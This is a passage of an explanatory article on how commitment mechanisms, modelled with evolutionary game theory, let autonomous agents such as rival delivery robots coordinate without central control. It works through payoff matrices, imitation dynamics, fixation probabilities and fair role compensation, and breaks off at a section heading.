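# Commitment mechanisms for coordinating autonomous agents without central control

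## What does it mean for autonomous agents to coordinate by commitment?

A commitment mechanism lets independent parties settle, before they act, what each will do and the penalty for doing something else. Contracts, deposits and pledges are everyday examples. Computer scientists study such mechanisms as a way for autonomous agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) to coordinate without a central controller. Agents coordinate when their choices fit together, so that two machines do not block the same doorway or leave a job undone because each expected the other to do it. Much of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that studies which behaviors spread through a population when individuals copy those who do better.

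### Two robots and a short route

Suppose two delivery robots from rival firms set out at the same moment for the same street. Each can take a narrow pavement or a slower detour. The pavement is the best route for either robot alone, but if both take it, they get in each other's way and lose more time than the detour would have added.

Something similar happened in Chicago at the end of August 2026. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several Coco robots rerouted simultaneously as they left their station and clustered on the sidewalk. The robots all belonged to one company, which could correct its own software, whereas rival firms have no common software to correct. OSRF, a robotics foundation that develops tools for running mixed fleets, makes the same distinction. It says that robots from one manufacturer have information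 about each other and keep out of each other's way, but that buildings with robots from several makers remain an open problem.

The obvious remedy is a fixed rule. *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings's 1993 review of the field, describes "social laws", modelled on traffic rules, which every programmer agrees to build into his own agent. Such laws work well where one rule suits everybody. But if both robots follow the rule "take the shortest route", both end up on the pavement. The rule "firm A goes first" separates them but gives firm A the better route every day, so firm B has little reason to install it. Taking turns is fairer, but it doesn't allow for mornings when one robot is carrying a hot meal and the other a parcel that nobody is waiting for. Any such rule also requires both firms to agree beforehand to adopt it.

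The robots also can't coordinate just by watching each other. In Jennings's example, a robot sees another heading for exit 2 and therefore chooses exit 1. But the other robot is only going to exit 2 to pick something up, and still plans to leave by exit 1.

A single announcement can be enough to coordinate two robots, even if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the sender. Economists call such messages "cheap talk". If robot A announces that it will take the pavement and robot B receives the message, B does best by going round, so A has no reason to lie. The economist Charness makes this point about the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to end up in the same place but prefer different places. He adds that the outcome depends on which player gets to signal. This is a problem for the robots because each firm will want its own machine to send the message. In laboratory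 tests of the same game, reported in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found that one-way messages resolved the problem best. Two-way messages led to more conflict, although three rounds worked better than one. Robot fleets show a similar pattern. According to OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, a shared space can hold one fleet that reports its movements but accepts no control, because the other fleets can plan around it. With two such fleets, avoiding deadlock becomes nearly impossible.

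Experiments with agents built on language models give more support to talk, though the results are mixed. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play repeated games with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages cut the rate at which agents switched action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average payoffs rose in all four games. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents drew on a limited common supply. Under competitive conditions, conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, but only a third of those rounds reached the best joint result. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o coordinated less well in the Battle of the Sexes with messages than without,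 though they had few runs and wide confidence intervals. Talk is clearly useful, but it leaves much unsolved when interests compete, and an agent faces no penalty for saying one thing and doing another.

### Three problems that agreements have to solve

How much an agreement must do depends on the game the agents are playing. A payoff matrix lists what each agent gets for each combination of choices, in whatever units the agent's owner cares about, such as minutes or money.

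In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. Both get the reward R if they cooperate and the punishment payoff P if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator the "sucker's" payoff S. The game requires T > R > P > S. With the values that Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, use in their main example, the row player's payoffs are:

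| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 1 | S = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = 2 | P = 0 |

Defecting yields more in either column, so two players who each follow their own interest end with 0 apiece when they could have had 1.

The public goods game extends this trap to a group. In its standard form, each of N players may pay c into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of r, where 1 < r < N, and all N players share it equally whether or not they paid. If k players contribute, each contributor gains rck/N − c and everyone else gains rck/N. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, each player gains 2 if all contribute. A player who holds back while the other four pay gains 2.4, but if everyone reasons that way, nobody contributes.

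The robots face a different problem. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, model it as two firms choosing between a high-benefit technology H and a low-benefit technology L in the same market. For the robots, H is the pavement and L the way round. The benefits are b_H and b_L and the costs c_H and c_L. If both make the same choice, each keeps only a fraction α of the benefit. This fraction is the crowding factor, and a low value makes it important to choose differently. With illustrative values b_H = 6, b_L = 4, both costs 1 and α = 0.5, the row player gets:

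| | Other takes H | Other takes L |
|---|---|---|
| **Take H** | a = αb_H − c_H = 2 | b = b_H − c_H = 5 |
| **Take L** | c = b_L − c_L = 3 | d = αb_L − c_L = 1 |

Two outcomes are good here, each worth 8 to the pair, but each firm prefers the one in which it gets 5. The Battle of the Sexes poses the same difficulty for players who want to choose the same option. In the version Buscemi and colleagues used, agreeing on either option gives one player 10 and the other 7, and failing to agree gives both nothing.

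An agreement between the robots therefore has to assign the roles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the only outcome worth agreeing on is that everyone cooperates, so "let us cooperate" is a complete offer, but "let us coordinate" leaves open which robot goes round. The robot in the better role will usually also need to pay the one in the worse role, which is known as role compensation (θ). Ogbo and colleagues point out that no firm would willingly commit to taking L unless the firm taking H compensates it.

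Crowding also determines whether the agreement needs to be enforced. At α = 0.5, the robot sent the long way round has no reason to cheat, since joining the other on the pavement would bring it 2 instead of 3. At α = 0.8, the same move would bring it 3.8 but reduce the pair's total from 8 to 7.6. The robots then have to settle who does what and also resist a temptation much like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

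### What a commitment contains

A commitment here is an agreement made before an interaction that says what each party will do and what happens if it does not. In Han and colleagues' simplified version, a proposer asks its partner to commit to cooperating. If the partner refuses, they do not play. If it accepts, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the partner must compensate the proposer if it defects.

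Two quantities determine whether a commitment is worth making. The arrangement cost (ε) is what it takes to set up the deal, which for a robot might be the time and messages spent negotiating. In this model, the proposer bears it. The breach payment (δ) is what a party loses by breaking the deal, either as compensation to the others or as a fine. In the main example, ε is 0.05 and δ is 4. A partner that accepts and then defects gets T = 2, pays 4 and ends at −2, whereas it would have earned 1 by cooperating. The proposer it cheated gets −1 + 4 − 0.05 = 2.95, more than it would have earned if both had cooperated. Once a partner has accepted, it does better by honouring the deal whenever δ is greater than T − R, which is 1 here.

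A commitment differs from ordinary punishment because both sides accept the penalty in advance. Han and colleagues argue that this consent gives the penalty a justification that an unannounced one lacks. The penalty also compensates the injured party, whereas in the usual models a player who punishes a defector only loses more of their own payoff.

But why would anyone believe that δ will really fall due? From the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, Han and colleagues take four grounds for expecting a party to keep a commitment:

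- The situation itself may make keeping it worthwhile, as it does for the robot on the long route when α is 0.5.
- A third party may control the incentives, for instance a marketplace that holds a deposit from each firm.
- The party may have staked its reputation, so that breaking this deal costs it later ones.
- Emotion may hold it to its word, as guilt or loyalty does with people.

Incentives created by the situation or controlled by a third party work like collateral on a loan, because they change what is in the party's interest. Reputation and emotion, on this account, leave the option of reneging open. The model represents all four only through the payoffs, and it deliberately leaves out repeated meetings and reputation. That is a reasonable way to isolate the mechanism's effect, but it means the model shows how large δ must be and not where it will come from. Delivery robots have no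 obvious equivalent of guilt, so their designers will mostly have to get δ from the other three sources.

### Two research traditions

In research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science concerned with many interacting programs, Jennings defines a commitment as a pledge to undertake a course of action, and a convention as a means of monitoring that pledge as circumstances change. He argues that every coordination mechanism can ultimately be reduced to these two. If the robot on the long route finds its street closed, it needs a convention to determine what to do about its commitment to take that street. Under one of his sample conventions, an agent drops a commitment that it has fulfilled, cannot fulfil or no longer has a motive for, and then tells the agents that depend on it. How readily an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. Jennings cites experiments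 by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans outperformed cautious ones, although a more sophisticated convention became more valuable where conditions changed fast.

Jennings places commitments in the mental states of agents. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, objects that nobody can inspect the mind of a program someone else wrote. He treats a commitment as a public relation in which a debtor owes a creditor some result once some condition holds, within a setting such as eBay that can penalise a seller who fails to deliver. His best example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane. It is committed to every passenger and cannot possibly aim to board them all. If too many turn up, it compensates those left behind and still comes out ahead on average. (Singh also uses "convention" in another sense, for the shared understanding of what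 a message means: a price quote is an offer in ordinary commerce and mere information on a stock exchange.)

Evolutionary game theory addresses the question raised by the airline case of whether agents that make and keep commitments can compete with agents that do not. Its models include proposers, acceptors that honour deals but never pay to arrange them, fake committers that accept deals and then break them, and agents that refuse to commit. Agents tend to imitate those that earn more. Commitment can fail in such a population even when everybody would gain from it. For example, if ε, the cost of arranging a commitment, is large, acceptors can prosper as commitment free-riders, benefiting from agreements that others paid to arrange, until too few proposers remain.

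The two lines of work have developed largely in parallel, and each takes for granted something the other studies. Under Singh's account, the airline has violated its commitment to the hundred-and-first passenger, but the account does not predict whether airlines that overbook will drive out the rest. The evolutionary models can address that question, but they assume that both sides know what they agreed and can tell when one of them breaks the agreement. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) explains why this shared knowledge is hard to secure when messages arrive at different times and the parties observe different events. Robot A may cancel in good faith while robot B, which has not yet received the message, is already on the long route and expecting compensation.

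### What "self-organised" requires

Ogbo and colleagues offer their results as a guide to designing self-organised systems. Coordination is self-organised when it arises from the agents' own local decisions, with no central controller assigning actions. Each agent must be free to propose, accept or refuse a commitment, and to decide whether to keep it. Jennings notes two practical problems with a central controller: keeping one agent informed of everything would swamp the available bandwidth, and its failure would leave the other agents unusable.

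Negotiation alone does not meet this standard. In the system OSRF describes, a central database holds the intended routes of all participating fleets and notifies them when two routes conflict. The fleet managers then exchange proposals, but a judge installed by whoever set up the system, not the fleets, picks the set of routes they should follow.

An outside enforcer is easier to reconcile with self-organisation, because it can collect δ from a firm that broke its word without telling the firm's robot where to drive. Such an enforcer may well be necessary where neither the situation nor reputation makes breach unattractive, since a promise between strangers is then not credible, even if it names a penalty. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) accordingly adds an institution's incentives to the same technology game. The enforcer can stay small if the parties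 report breaches and can prove them, because it then only has to hear disputes. If it must watch every robot, it has the same bandwidth problem as the controller it was meant to replace.

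## How does evolutionary game theory test whether making commitments pays?

An enforcer that collects δ protects a proposer against cheats, but the proposer still has to pay ε, and agents that never pay it may do better. Evolutionary game theory tests this by putting the competing strategies into one population and calculating how much time the population spends using each. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) interpret such models both biologically, with successful types leaving more offspring, and culturally, with individuals imitating those that do better. Imitation demands far less of individuals than the reasoning classical game theory assumes. The cultural interpretation suits software because an operator who sees a rival's robots finishing earlier can install a similar program.

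In 2012, Han and colleagues published the simplest commitment model of this kind. It uses the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which partners meet only once.

### Four strategies

Proposers and fake committers compete here with two other strategies. Unconditional cooperators accept any proposal and always cooperate, but never propose. Defectors refuse every proposal and always defect.

The table gives the row player's payoff, first as a formula and then for the published example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 4.

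| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | R − ε/2 = 0.975 | R − ε = 0.95 | −ε = −0.05 | S + δ − ε = 2.95 |
| **Cooperator** | R = 1 | R = 1 | S = −1 | S = −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 |
| **Fake committer** | T − δ = −2 | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one of them needs to spend ε on the deal, so each spends ε/2 on average. When a proposer meets a defector, they don't play the game, but the proposer has still spent ε. Han and colleagues leave out cooperators that refuse to commit and defectors that propose, because each does no better than some other strategy in the model, which would eliminate it.

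Proposers do well against other proposers and very well against fake committers. However, they are vulnerable to cooperators, as the first column shows. In a population of proposers, a cooperator earns 1 while the proposers earn 0.975, because the cooperator never gives up any payoff to arrange a deal.

### Imitation and mutation

In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose k of the N agents use strategy A and the rest use B. Writing π_AB for what A earns against B, the average payoffs are:

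f_A(k) = [(k − 1)π_AA + (N − k)π_AB] / (N − 1)

f_B(k) = [kπ_BA + (N − k − 1)π_BB] / (N − 1)

The subtracted ones are there because no agent plays against itself. At each step, chance picks two agents. The first, which uses A, switches to the second one's strategy B with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took from statistical mechanics. The parameter β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0 the agent copies its partner half the time, whatever the two earn, and at very large β it always copies the better earner. At β = 1, the value in the published example, an agent copies a partner that earns 1 more 73% of the time, and one that earns 0.05 more 51% of the time. It therefore sometimes copies a partner that earns less. A later study, *The evolutionary advantage of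 guilt*, uses the same rule and also sets β = 1, on the grounds that this is consistent with earlier work and with behavioural experiments on people. For software, the right value would depend on how carefully operators compare results before they change programs.

Imitation can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, so the model adds mutation. With a small probability μ, an agent switches to a different strategy at random instead of imitating. For delivery robots, a mutation might be a firm trying out a new release.

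### How likely is one mutant to take over?

Imagine that one agent has switched to A while the other 99 still use B. From then on, the number of A-users moves up or down by one at a time, with these probabilities:

T⁺(k) = (k/N) × ((N − k)/N) × 1 / (1 + e^(−β[f_A(k) − f_B(k)]))

T⁻(k) = (k/N) × ((N − k)/N) × 1 / (1 + e^(+β[f_A(k) − f_B(k)]))

The first two factors give the chance of picking one agent of each type in the right order, and the last is the Fermi rule. Dividing T⁻ by T⁺ leaves a very simple ratio, g_k = e^(−β[f_A(k) − f_B(k)]), which is above 1 when A is earning less than B. The fixation probability, the chance that A's users eventually make up the whole population, is then:

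ρ = 1 / (1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + … + g₁g₂⋯g_(N−1))

If A and B always earn the same, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N, or 0.01 for 100 agents. Selection favors a mutant if its ρ exceeds this neutral benchmark.

For the published example, with N = 100 and β = 1, the formula gives roughly these values:

| Existing population | Mutant | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers | Cooperator | 0.03 |
| Cooperators | Defector | 0.64 |
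| Cooperators | Fake committer | 0.64 |
| Defectors | Proposer | 0.05 |
| Fake committers | Proposer | 0.95 |

Defectors and fake committers earn the same payoff against each other, so either replaces the other with the neutral probability of 0.01. All other takeovers have a probability below 0.001.

A lone proposer among defectors loses 0.05 each time one refuses, while the defectors earn 0. Proposers earn more than defectors only once there are six of them, because they then meet one another often enough to make up for the refusals. Until then they can spread only by chance, which the Fermi rule allows because players sometimes copy a strategy that earns less than their own.

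### The cycle and the long-run result

If mutations are rare enough, each mutant has either taken over or died out before the next one appears. The population is then nearly always uniform, and its history reduces to jumps between four states. Such a process, in which the next state depends only on the present one, is a Markov chain. With q strategies, a mutant is equally likely to use any of the q − 1 absent ones, so the chance that the next mutation moves the population from B to A is:

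M_BA = ρ(A invading B) / (q − 1)

With the remaining probability, the population stays in its current state. The stationary distribution is the set of long-run shares s that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged, so s_A = Σ s_B M_BA, where the sum runs over all states B, including A. It is the eigenvector of the transpose of M with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries add up to 1.

For the example, Han and colleagues report that the population spends 77% of the time in the proposer state (where everyone proposes commitments), 19% in the defector state (where nobody cooperates), and 2% in each of the other two states.

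The invasion probabilities explain the figures. A cooperator takes over a population of proposers after about 95 mutants have appeared, on average. Cooperators last for only about two mutants because they have no defence against fake committers or defectors, which are equally likely to replace them. Proposers usually displace fake committers after about three mutants, but displacing defectors takes about fifty. The cycle then starts again. Only about half of the cycles include the long defector phase, so the population spends much less time in it overall than in the proposer phase.

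Collapse starts when everyone is honest, because arranging deals then seems wasteful and agents that skip it do slightly better. Defectors almost never displace proposers directly.

According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011), this calculation holds for most games if the mutation rate is below 1/(N ln N), which is about 0.002 for 100 agents. Han and colleagues also simulated the full process at higher rates, and proposers remained the most common type at every rate up to 0.1.

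### Conditions on cost and compensation

Two shortcuts show when a strategy succeeds without going through the whole chain. Both assume a large population. A is advantageous against B, meaning that a single A mutant has a better than neutral chance of taking over, if:

π_AA + 2π_AB > π_BA + 2π_BB

The factor of 2 arises because, as Traulsen and Hauert explain, an invader has on average one-third of its interactions with its own type and two-thirds with the other. A is risk-dominant over B, meaning that it takes over a population of B more easily than B takes over a population of A, if:

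π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB

For proposers against defectors, the first condition requires R − 5ε/2 > 0, or ε < 2R/5, which is 0.4 in the example. For proposers against fake committers, the first condition requires δ > (T − R − 2S)/3 + 5ε/6 and the second requires δ > (T − R − S)/2 + 3ε/4. Both thresholds are about 1.04 when ε = 0.05. The published values, ε = 0.05 and δ = 4, easily satisfy these conditions.

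I would be wary of 0.4 as a design limit, however.

The one-third rule behind it holds for weak selection, as Traulsen and Hauert stress, and selection is not weak at β = 1 with 100 agents. At ε = 0.2, well inside the limit, the full formula gives a lone proposer among defectors about a 0.006 chance of taking over, below the neutral chance of 0.01. Risk dominance holds at any β under the Fermi rule, but it only compares the chances of takeover in each direction, and both can be tiny.

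Population size also affects the result. Proposers must make up about 5% of the population before they outperform defectors, which means six agents in 100 but about 50 in 1,000. With 1,000 agents and all else equal, the same formulas predict that the population spends about 70% of the time in the defector state and less than 30% in the proposer state. The 77% figure therefore applies to a small population, where a few proposers can reach the threshold by chance.

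### What a breach payment of 4 assumes

At δ = 4, a partner who cheats is worth 2.95 to the proposer and an honest one only about 1, so the proposer would gain by provoking a breach or by reporting one that never happened. Neither is possible in the model, because strategies are fixed and everyone knows who defected, but real operators could do both.

The result does not depend on this windfall. At δ = 2 the proposer earns 0.95 whether its partner cheats or cooperates, and by the same formulas the proposer's share of the time falls by less than one percentage point. A designer can therefore set the payment at roughly the victim's loss and remove most of the incentive to manufacture claims.

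Collecting the compensation is a harder problem. The model assumes that a fake committer can always pay and that collection costs nothing, but *Words are not Wind* (2023) points out that the whole approach depends on enforceable compensation.

Partial enforcement can be enough. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) suggests replacing the compensation δ with pδ when a victim receives it only with probability p. Meeting the threshold of 1.04 then requires collection in about 26% of cases at δ = 4 and about 52% at δ = 2. A smaller payment gives less reason for false claims but needs more reliable collection.

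### Adding the commitment free-rider

The 2013 paper changes the model so that proposers pay ε only if the partner accepts. It also adds a fifth strategy, a commitment free-rider that defects when nobody offers it a deal. Against a proposer, the free-rider earns R and the proposer earns R − ε.

The conditions are simplest in the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. Proposers are risk-dominant over defectors, fake committers and free-riders if:

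ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4

Free-riders determine how high ε can be, and fake committers determine how high δ must be. With b = 2 and c = 1, which give the payoffs used above, ε must be below 0.67, and when ε is 0.05, δ must be above about 1.04. If ε exceeds its limit, free-riders come to dominate, followed by defectors. Raising δ further above its threshold hardly helps, so a designer's spare effort is better spent on lowering the cost of arranging agreements, or sharing that cost, than on harsher penalties.

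Deducting ε only when a proposal is accepted also removes the difficult start. With the original four strategies and 1,000 agents, this change alone brings the proposers' share of the time back up to about 65%. Robots could get much of this benefit by checking whether a partner is interested before drawing up terms.

The fifth strategy, however, fits poorly with the Markov chain's assumption that one strategy soon takes over the population. A free-rider among proposers earns 1 while the proposers earn 0.975, but a proposer among free-riders earns 0.95 while the free-riders earn 0 from one another. Each does better when it is rare, so the two tend to coexist. For games of this type, *How small are small mutation rates?* puts the safe mutation rate below e^(−N)/√N, which for 100 agents is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, far lower than the rate at which any real population changes its software.

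Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, therefore used a method that allows mixed populations. In one-shot games, proposers and free-riding acceptors did coexist over a wide range of costs. When ε is due only on acceptance, they estimate the proposers' share of the mixture at 1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2), or about 97% in the running example. Here the acceptors slightly reduced cooperation and did nothing to keep defectors out. When proposers had to pay in advance, as in the 2012 model, the acceptors were needed to stop pure defectors from taking over. Whether free-riding on agreements is harmful thus depends on when proposers pay to arrange them.

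### Comparison with costly punishment

The usual alternative in this literature is costly punishment. A punisher cooperates without any prior agreement, and if its partner defects, it gives up some of its own payoff, here also ε, to reduce the partner's payoff by δ. The difficulty, according to Traulsen and Hauert, is that cooperators who leave the punishing to others do better than punishers, and rare punishers have to give up payoff again and again with little effect on the population.

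*A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas* (Han and Lenaerts, 2016) compares punishment and commitment on the same terms. Punishers are risk-dominant over the defecting strategies if δ > ε + 2c. This threshold is 2.05 in the example, about twice the threshold for proposers. The gap is much larger when measured by actual cooperation. According to the 2013 paper, punishment needs a δ of about 14 to achieve the cooperation that commitment achieves at an equally small cost.

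The payoffs suggest that this is because a higher fine keeps helping punishers get started, whereas proposers avoid losses to defectors by declining to play. A punisher loses a total of 1.05 each time it meets a defector, from being defected against and from paying for the punishment. To earn more than defectors, punishers must make up about a quarter of the population when the fine δ is 4, but only about one in thirteen when it is 14.

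Some of the benefit credited to commitment comes from that option to decline. Traulsen and Hauert analyse a public goods game with punishers in which agents may also stay out for a small fixed income. With 100 agents and very strong imitation, they calculate that the population spends 94% of its time in the punisher state. If participation is compulsory, cooperation cannot recover once it has broken down. Punishment looks much better when agents can opt out, but the comparison in the 2013 paper gave only the proposers that option. A robot can turn down a trade but can't avoid an encounter with another robot already facing it on a pavement, so relying on the option to decline is a serious limitation for some applications.

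Commitment also loses its advantage over punishment when ε, the cost of arranging a commitment, is high. Commitment free-riders then outcompete the proposers, while punishers can still fine them for defecting. Han and Lenaerts tested a strategy that proposes a commitment with probability q and otherwise relies on punishment. Over a wide range of q, it produced more cooperation than either method alone, and the improvement was greatest when ε was high.

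### What an engineer can take from the method

These models are good for finding weak points. They show which rival strategy threatens an honest proposer and which parameter keeps that rival out. They also show that an apparently healthy population can decay because its members give up protection they no longer seem to need. An operator could watch for this, for example by tracking how many agents still ask for commitments when breaches have become rare.

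The percentages are much less useful as forecasts. At the highest mutation rate the small-mutation theory allows for 100 agents, one turn of the cycle takes roughly 55,000 imitation steps, or about 550 for each agent. If every operator reviewed its software once a month, one turn would take about 45 years. Over any realistic planning period, the starting population matters more than the stationary distribution. Han and colleagues' simulations at higher mutation rates are closer to practice.

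The assumption that agents copy success is plausible where operators can see how well rival programs perform and can obtain something similar. It fails if firms keep their results secret, or if one vendor updates a thousand robots overnight. Machines that work the same few streets are also unlikely to meet at random, as well-mixed models assume. The outcome can change if agents interact through a network or learn from their own experience.

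The most consequential simplification in these models may be that they include only a few fixed strategies. A fake committer in them cheats every time, even when its payoff is −2. A real one could honour small deals and break a large one, or cheat only where it expects collection to fail. An engineer can test such a strategy by adding it to the payoff matrix and rerunning the calculation, but only if they have thought of it.

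## How can agents agree to take unequal roles?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both parties to a commitment promise the same thing, but the two delivery robots need a commitment that gives them unequal roles. Ogbo and colleagues built their technology adoption game to study such commitments. They knew of no earlier work on how prior commitments affect the evolution of coordination, as opposed to cooperation.

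### Two versions of the game

As before, a is what a firm earns if both take the high option H, b if it alone does, c if it alone takes the low option L, and d if both take L. The published examples set both costs at 1 and b_L at 2, so c = 1. They differ in the benefit of the high option: b_H = 6 gives b = 5, and b_H = 3 gives b = 2. With a crowding factor α of 0.5, the row player earns:

| | b = 5: other takes H | b = 5: other takes L | b = 2: other takes H | b = 2: other takes L |
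|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take H** | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Take L** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When b = 5, a firm earns more by choosing H whatever the other firm does: 2 rather than 1 if the other also chooses H, and 5 rather than 0 if it doesn't. Two self-interested firms therefore both choose H and earn 2 each, although they would earn 6 in total if only one of them did. When b = 2, neither option is dominant. Each firm does best by choosing the opposite of its rival, and they disagree only about which of them gets H.

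H becomes dominant once a exceeds c, which happens at α = 1/3 in the first version and α = 2/3 in the second. At α = 0.5, H is therefore dominant only in the first version, where an agreement has to keep one firm in a role it would otherwise abandon. In the second version, the agreement mainly has to settle which firm takes which role.

### Eight strategies

A proposer asks its partner to take the other technology. HP proposers want H for themselves and offer to pay the partner θ₁ for taking L. LP proposers take L and ask the partner, who gets H, to pay them θ₂. Both role compensations are due after the game. The proposer pays the arrangement cost ε only if the partner accepts. If the partner refuses, both types of proposer play H.

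The other six strategies never propose:

- The acceptors HC and LC agree to either role and keep their word. Without an agreement, HC plays H and LC plays L.
- The refusers HN and LN turn down every proposal and play H and L respectively.
- The fake committers HF and LF accept, then choose the technology they agreed not to choose, and owe the breach payment δ. Without an agreement they play H and L respectively.

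Two agents that never propose play the original game. The table shows the outcomes when at least one agent proposes, first as a formula and then for b = 5, α = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 6, with θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = 2.5.

| Meeting | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| HP and an acceptor | b − ε − θ₁ = 2.5 | c + θ₁ = 2.5 |
| LP and an acceptor | c − ε + θ₂ = 2.5 | b − θ₂ = 2.5 |
| Either proposer and HN | a = 2 | a = 2 |
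| Either proposer and LN | b = 5 | c = 1 |
| HP and a fake committer | a − ε + δ = 7 | a − δ = −4 |
| LP and a fake committer | d − ε + δ = 5 | d − δ = −6 |
| Two proposers of the same type | (b + c − ε)/2 = 2.5 | (b + c − ε)/2 = 2.5 |

When an HP meets an LP, either may make the proposal. On average, HP earns (2b − ε − θ₁ − θ₂)/2 and LP earns (2c − ε + θ₁ + θ₂)/2. HP is therefore risk-dominant over LP if θ₁ + θ₂ < b − c, and LP is risk-dominant over HP if θ₁ + θ₂ > b − c.

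### The fair split

Ogbo and colleagues define an agreement as fair if both parties end up with the same payoff after paying for the arrangement. For HP, this means b − ε − θ₁ = c + θ₁, and for LP it means c − ε + θ₂ = b − θ₂. Solving the two equations gives:

θ₁ = (b − c − ε)/2 and θ₂ = (b − c + ε)/2

Either way, each party receives (b + c − ε)/2. In the example, the firm that proposes and takes H earns 5, spends 1 on the arrangement and pays its partner 1.5, which leaves 2.5. The partner earns 1 from L and receives 1.5, so it also has 2.5. If both had taken H, each would have had 2.

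The two compensations differ by ε because the acceptor reimburses half of the arrangement cost in both cases. HP recovers that half by paying less, and LP recovers it by asking for more. At b = 2 and ε = 1, θ₁ is 0 because the arrangement cost uses up the whole advantage of the better role.

The same numbers can be read as a bargain in which both firms take H and earn 2 if they reach no deal. The partner should refuse any θ₁ below a − c = 1, and the proposer should not offer more than b − ε − a = 2. The fair payment of 1.5 is halfway between these limits, so it splits the gain from agreement equally. This reading applies only when H is dominant. In the b = 2 version, the proposer plays H even if the partner refuses HP, so the partner still does best to take L and earn 1 without compensation. HP could then get the better role without paying, so the fair payment is more than it needs to offer.

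### How much crowding makes an agreement worthwhile?

Under the fair split, the conditions for commitment to succeed reduce to X > a, where X = (b + c − ε)/2 is each agent's payoff from an agreement. An HP and an acceptor each earn X when they meet, as do two proposers, while two HC acceptors earn a each. HP is therefore risk-dominant over HC if X + X > X + a. Against the refuser HN, which earns a from everyone that plays H, the condition is X + a > a + a.

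So proposers succeed if an agreement pays each party more than both would get by taking H. With b = 5, this means (6 − ε)/2 > 6α − 1, or:

α < 2/3 − ε/12

The thresholds are 0.658 for ε = 0.1, 0.583 for ε = 1 and 0.5 for ε = 2. The conditions involving strategies that default to L are easier to meet at these values. For b = 2, the condition becomes α < 5/6 − ε/6, which gives thresholds of 0.817, 0.667 and 0.5. When the two roles are less unequal, low-cost agreements are therefore useful over a wider range of crowding.

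Ogbo and colleagues calculated the stationary distribution for all eight strategies in a population of 100 agents, with δ = 6. As α rose, dominance shifted from proposers to the strategies HN and HC, close to the predicted thresholds at imitation strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Proposers also dominated over a wider range of ε and δ when α was lower.

Free-riding on the arrangement cost is much less of a problem here than in the donation game, where ε had to stay below two-thirds of what each player gained from cooperating. At b = 5 and α = 0.5, each firm would gain 1 from a costless agreement, but ε can be as high as 2 under the condition X > a because the role compensation passes half of ε on to the acceptor. If θ₁ were fixed at 2, acceptors would earn 3 and proposers 3 − ε, and the limit on ε would fall back to 0.67. Two firms that already have to settle a payment between them can therefore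 remove most of the incentive to let others propose by including the arrangement cost in that payment.

### Why commitments can lower welfare

For b = 5, two firms that choose differently earn 6 in total, and two that both take H earn 12α − 2. The totals are equal at α = 2/3. When α is higher, agreeing to choose differently is worse than both taking H, even if the agreement costs nothing to arrange. When α is slightly lower, the agreement is better before its cost is subtracted but not after. At α = 0.6 and ε = 1, for instance, firms that choose differently earn 6 rather than 5.2, but they have only 5 left after paying for the agreement.

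Ogbo and colleagues found that having commitments available could reduce the average payoff when α was high, especially when imitation was weak. In their example, α = 0.7 and β = 0.01. Everyone would earn 3.2 if all took H, but a population of proposers earns 2.5 when ε = 1. By the fixation formula, a refuser is only about 1.4 times as likely to take over that population as a proposer is to take over a population of refusers. The population therefore keeps returning to unneeded agreements that lower its payoff, whereas agents that copied only the better earners would abandon them.

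The model's proposers make this worse because they ignore α. They propose a division of roles whether the street is empty or crowded, and the acceptors always agree. Real software could avoid most of the loss by comparing X with a before proposing, provided it can estimate both.

Agreements bring a large benefit when crowding is severe. At α = 0.1 and b = 5, two firms that both take H lose 0.4 each, whereas an agreement with ε = 1 still yields 2.5. However, some of the reported improvement comes from the method's assumption that the population is almost always uniform, so that without commitments everyone takes H or everyone takes L. In the b = 2 version at α = 0.5, a mixture of 80% H-players and 20% L-players would be stable, and its members would earn 0.8 on average because some would meet a player of the other type by chance. The uniform population of H-players earns 0.5. An agreement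 with ε = 1 yields 1, so its real advantage is nearer 0.2 than 0.5. No such correction is needed for b = 5 at α = 0.5, where H is dominant and L-players would die out.

### Strict and generous proposers

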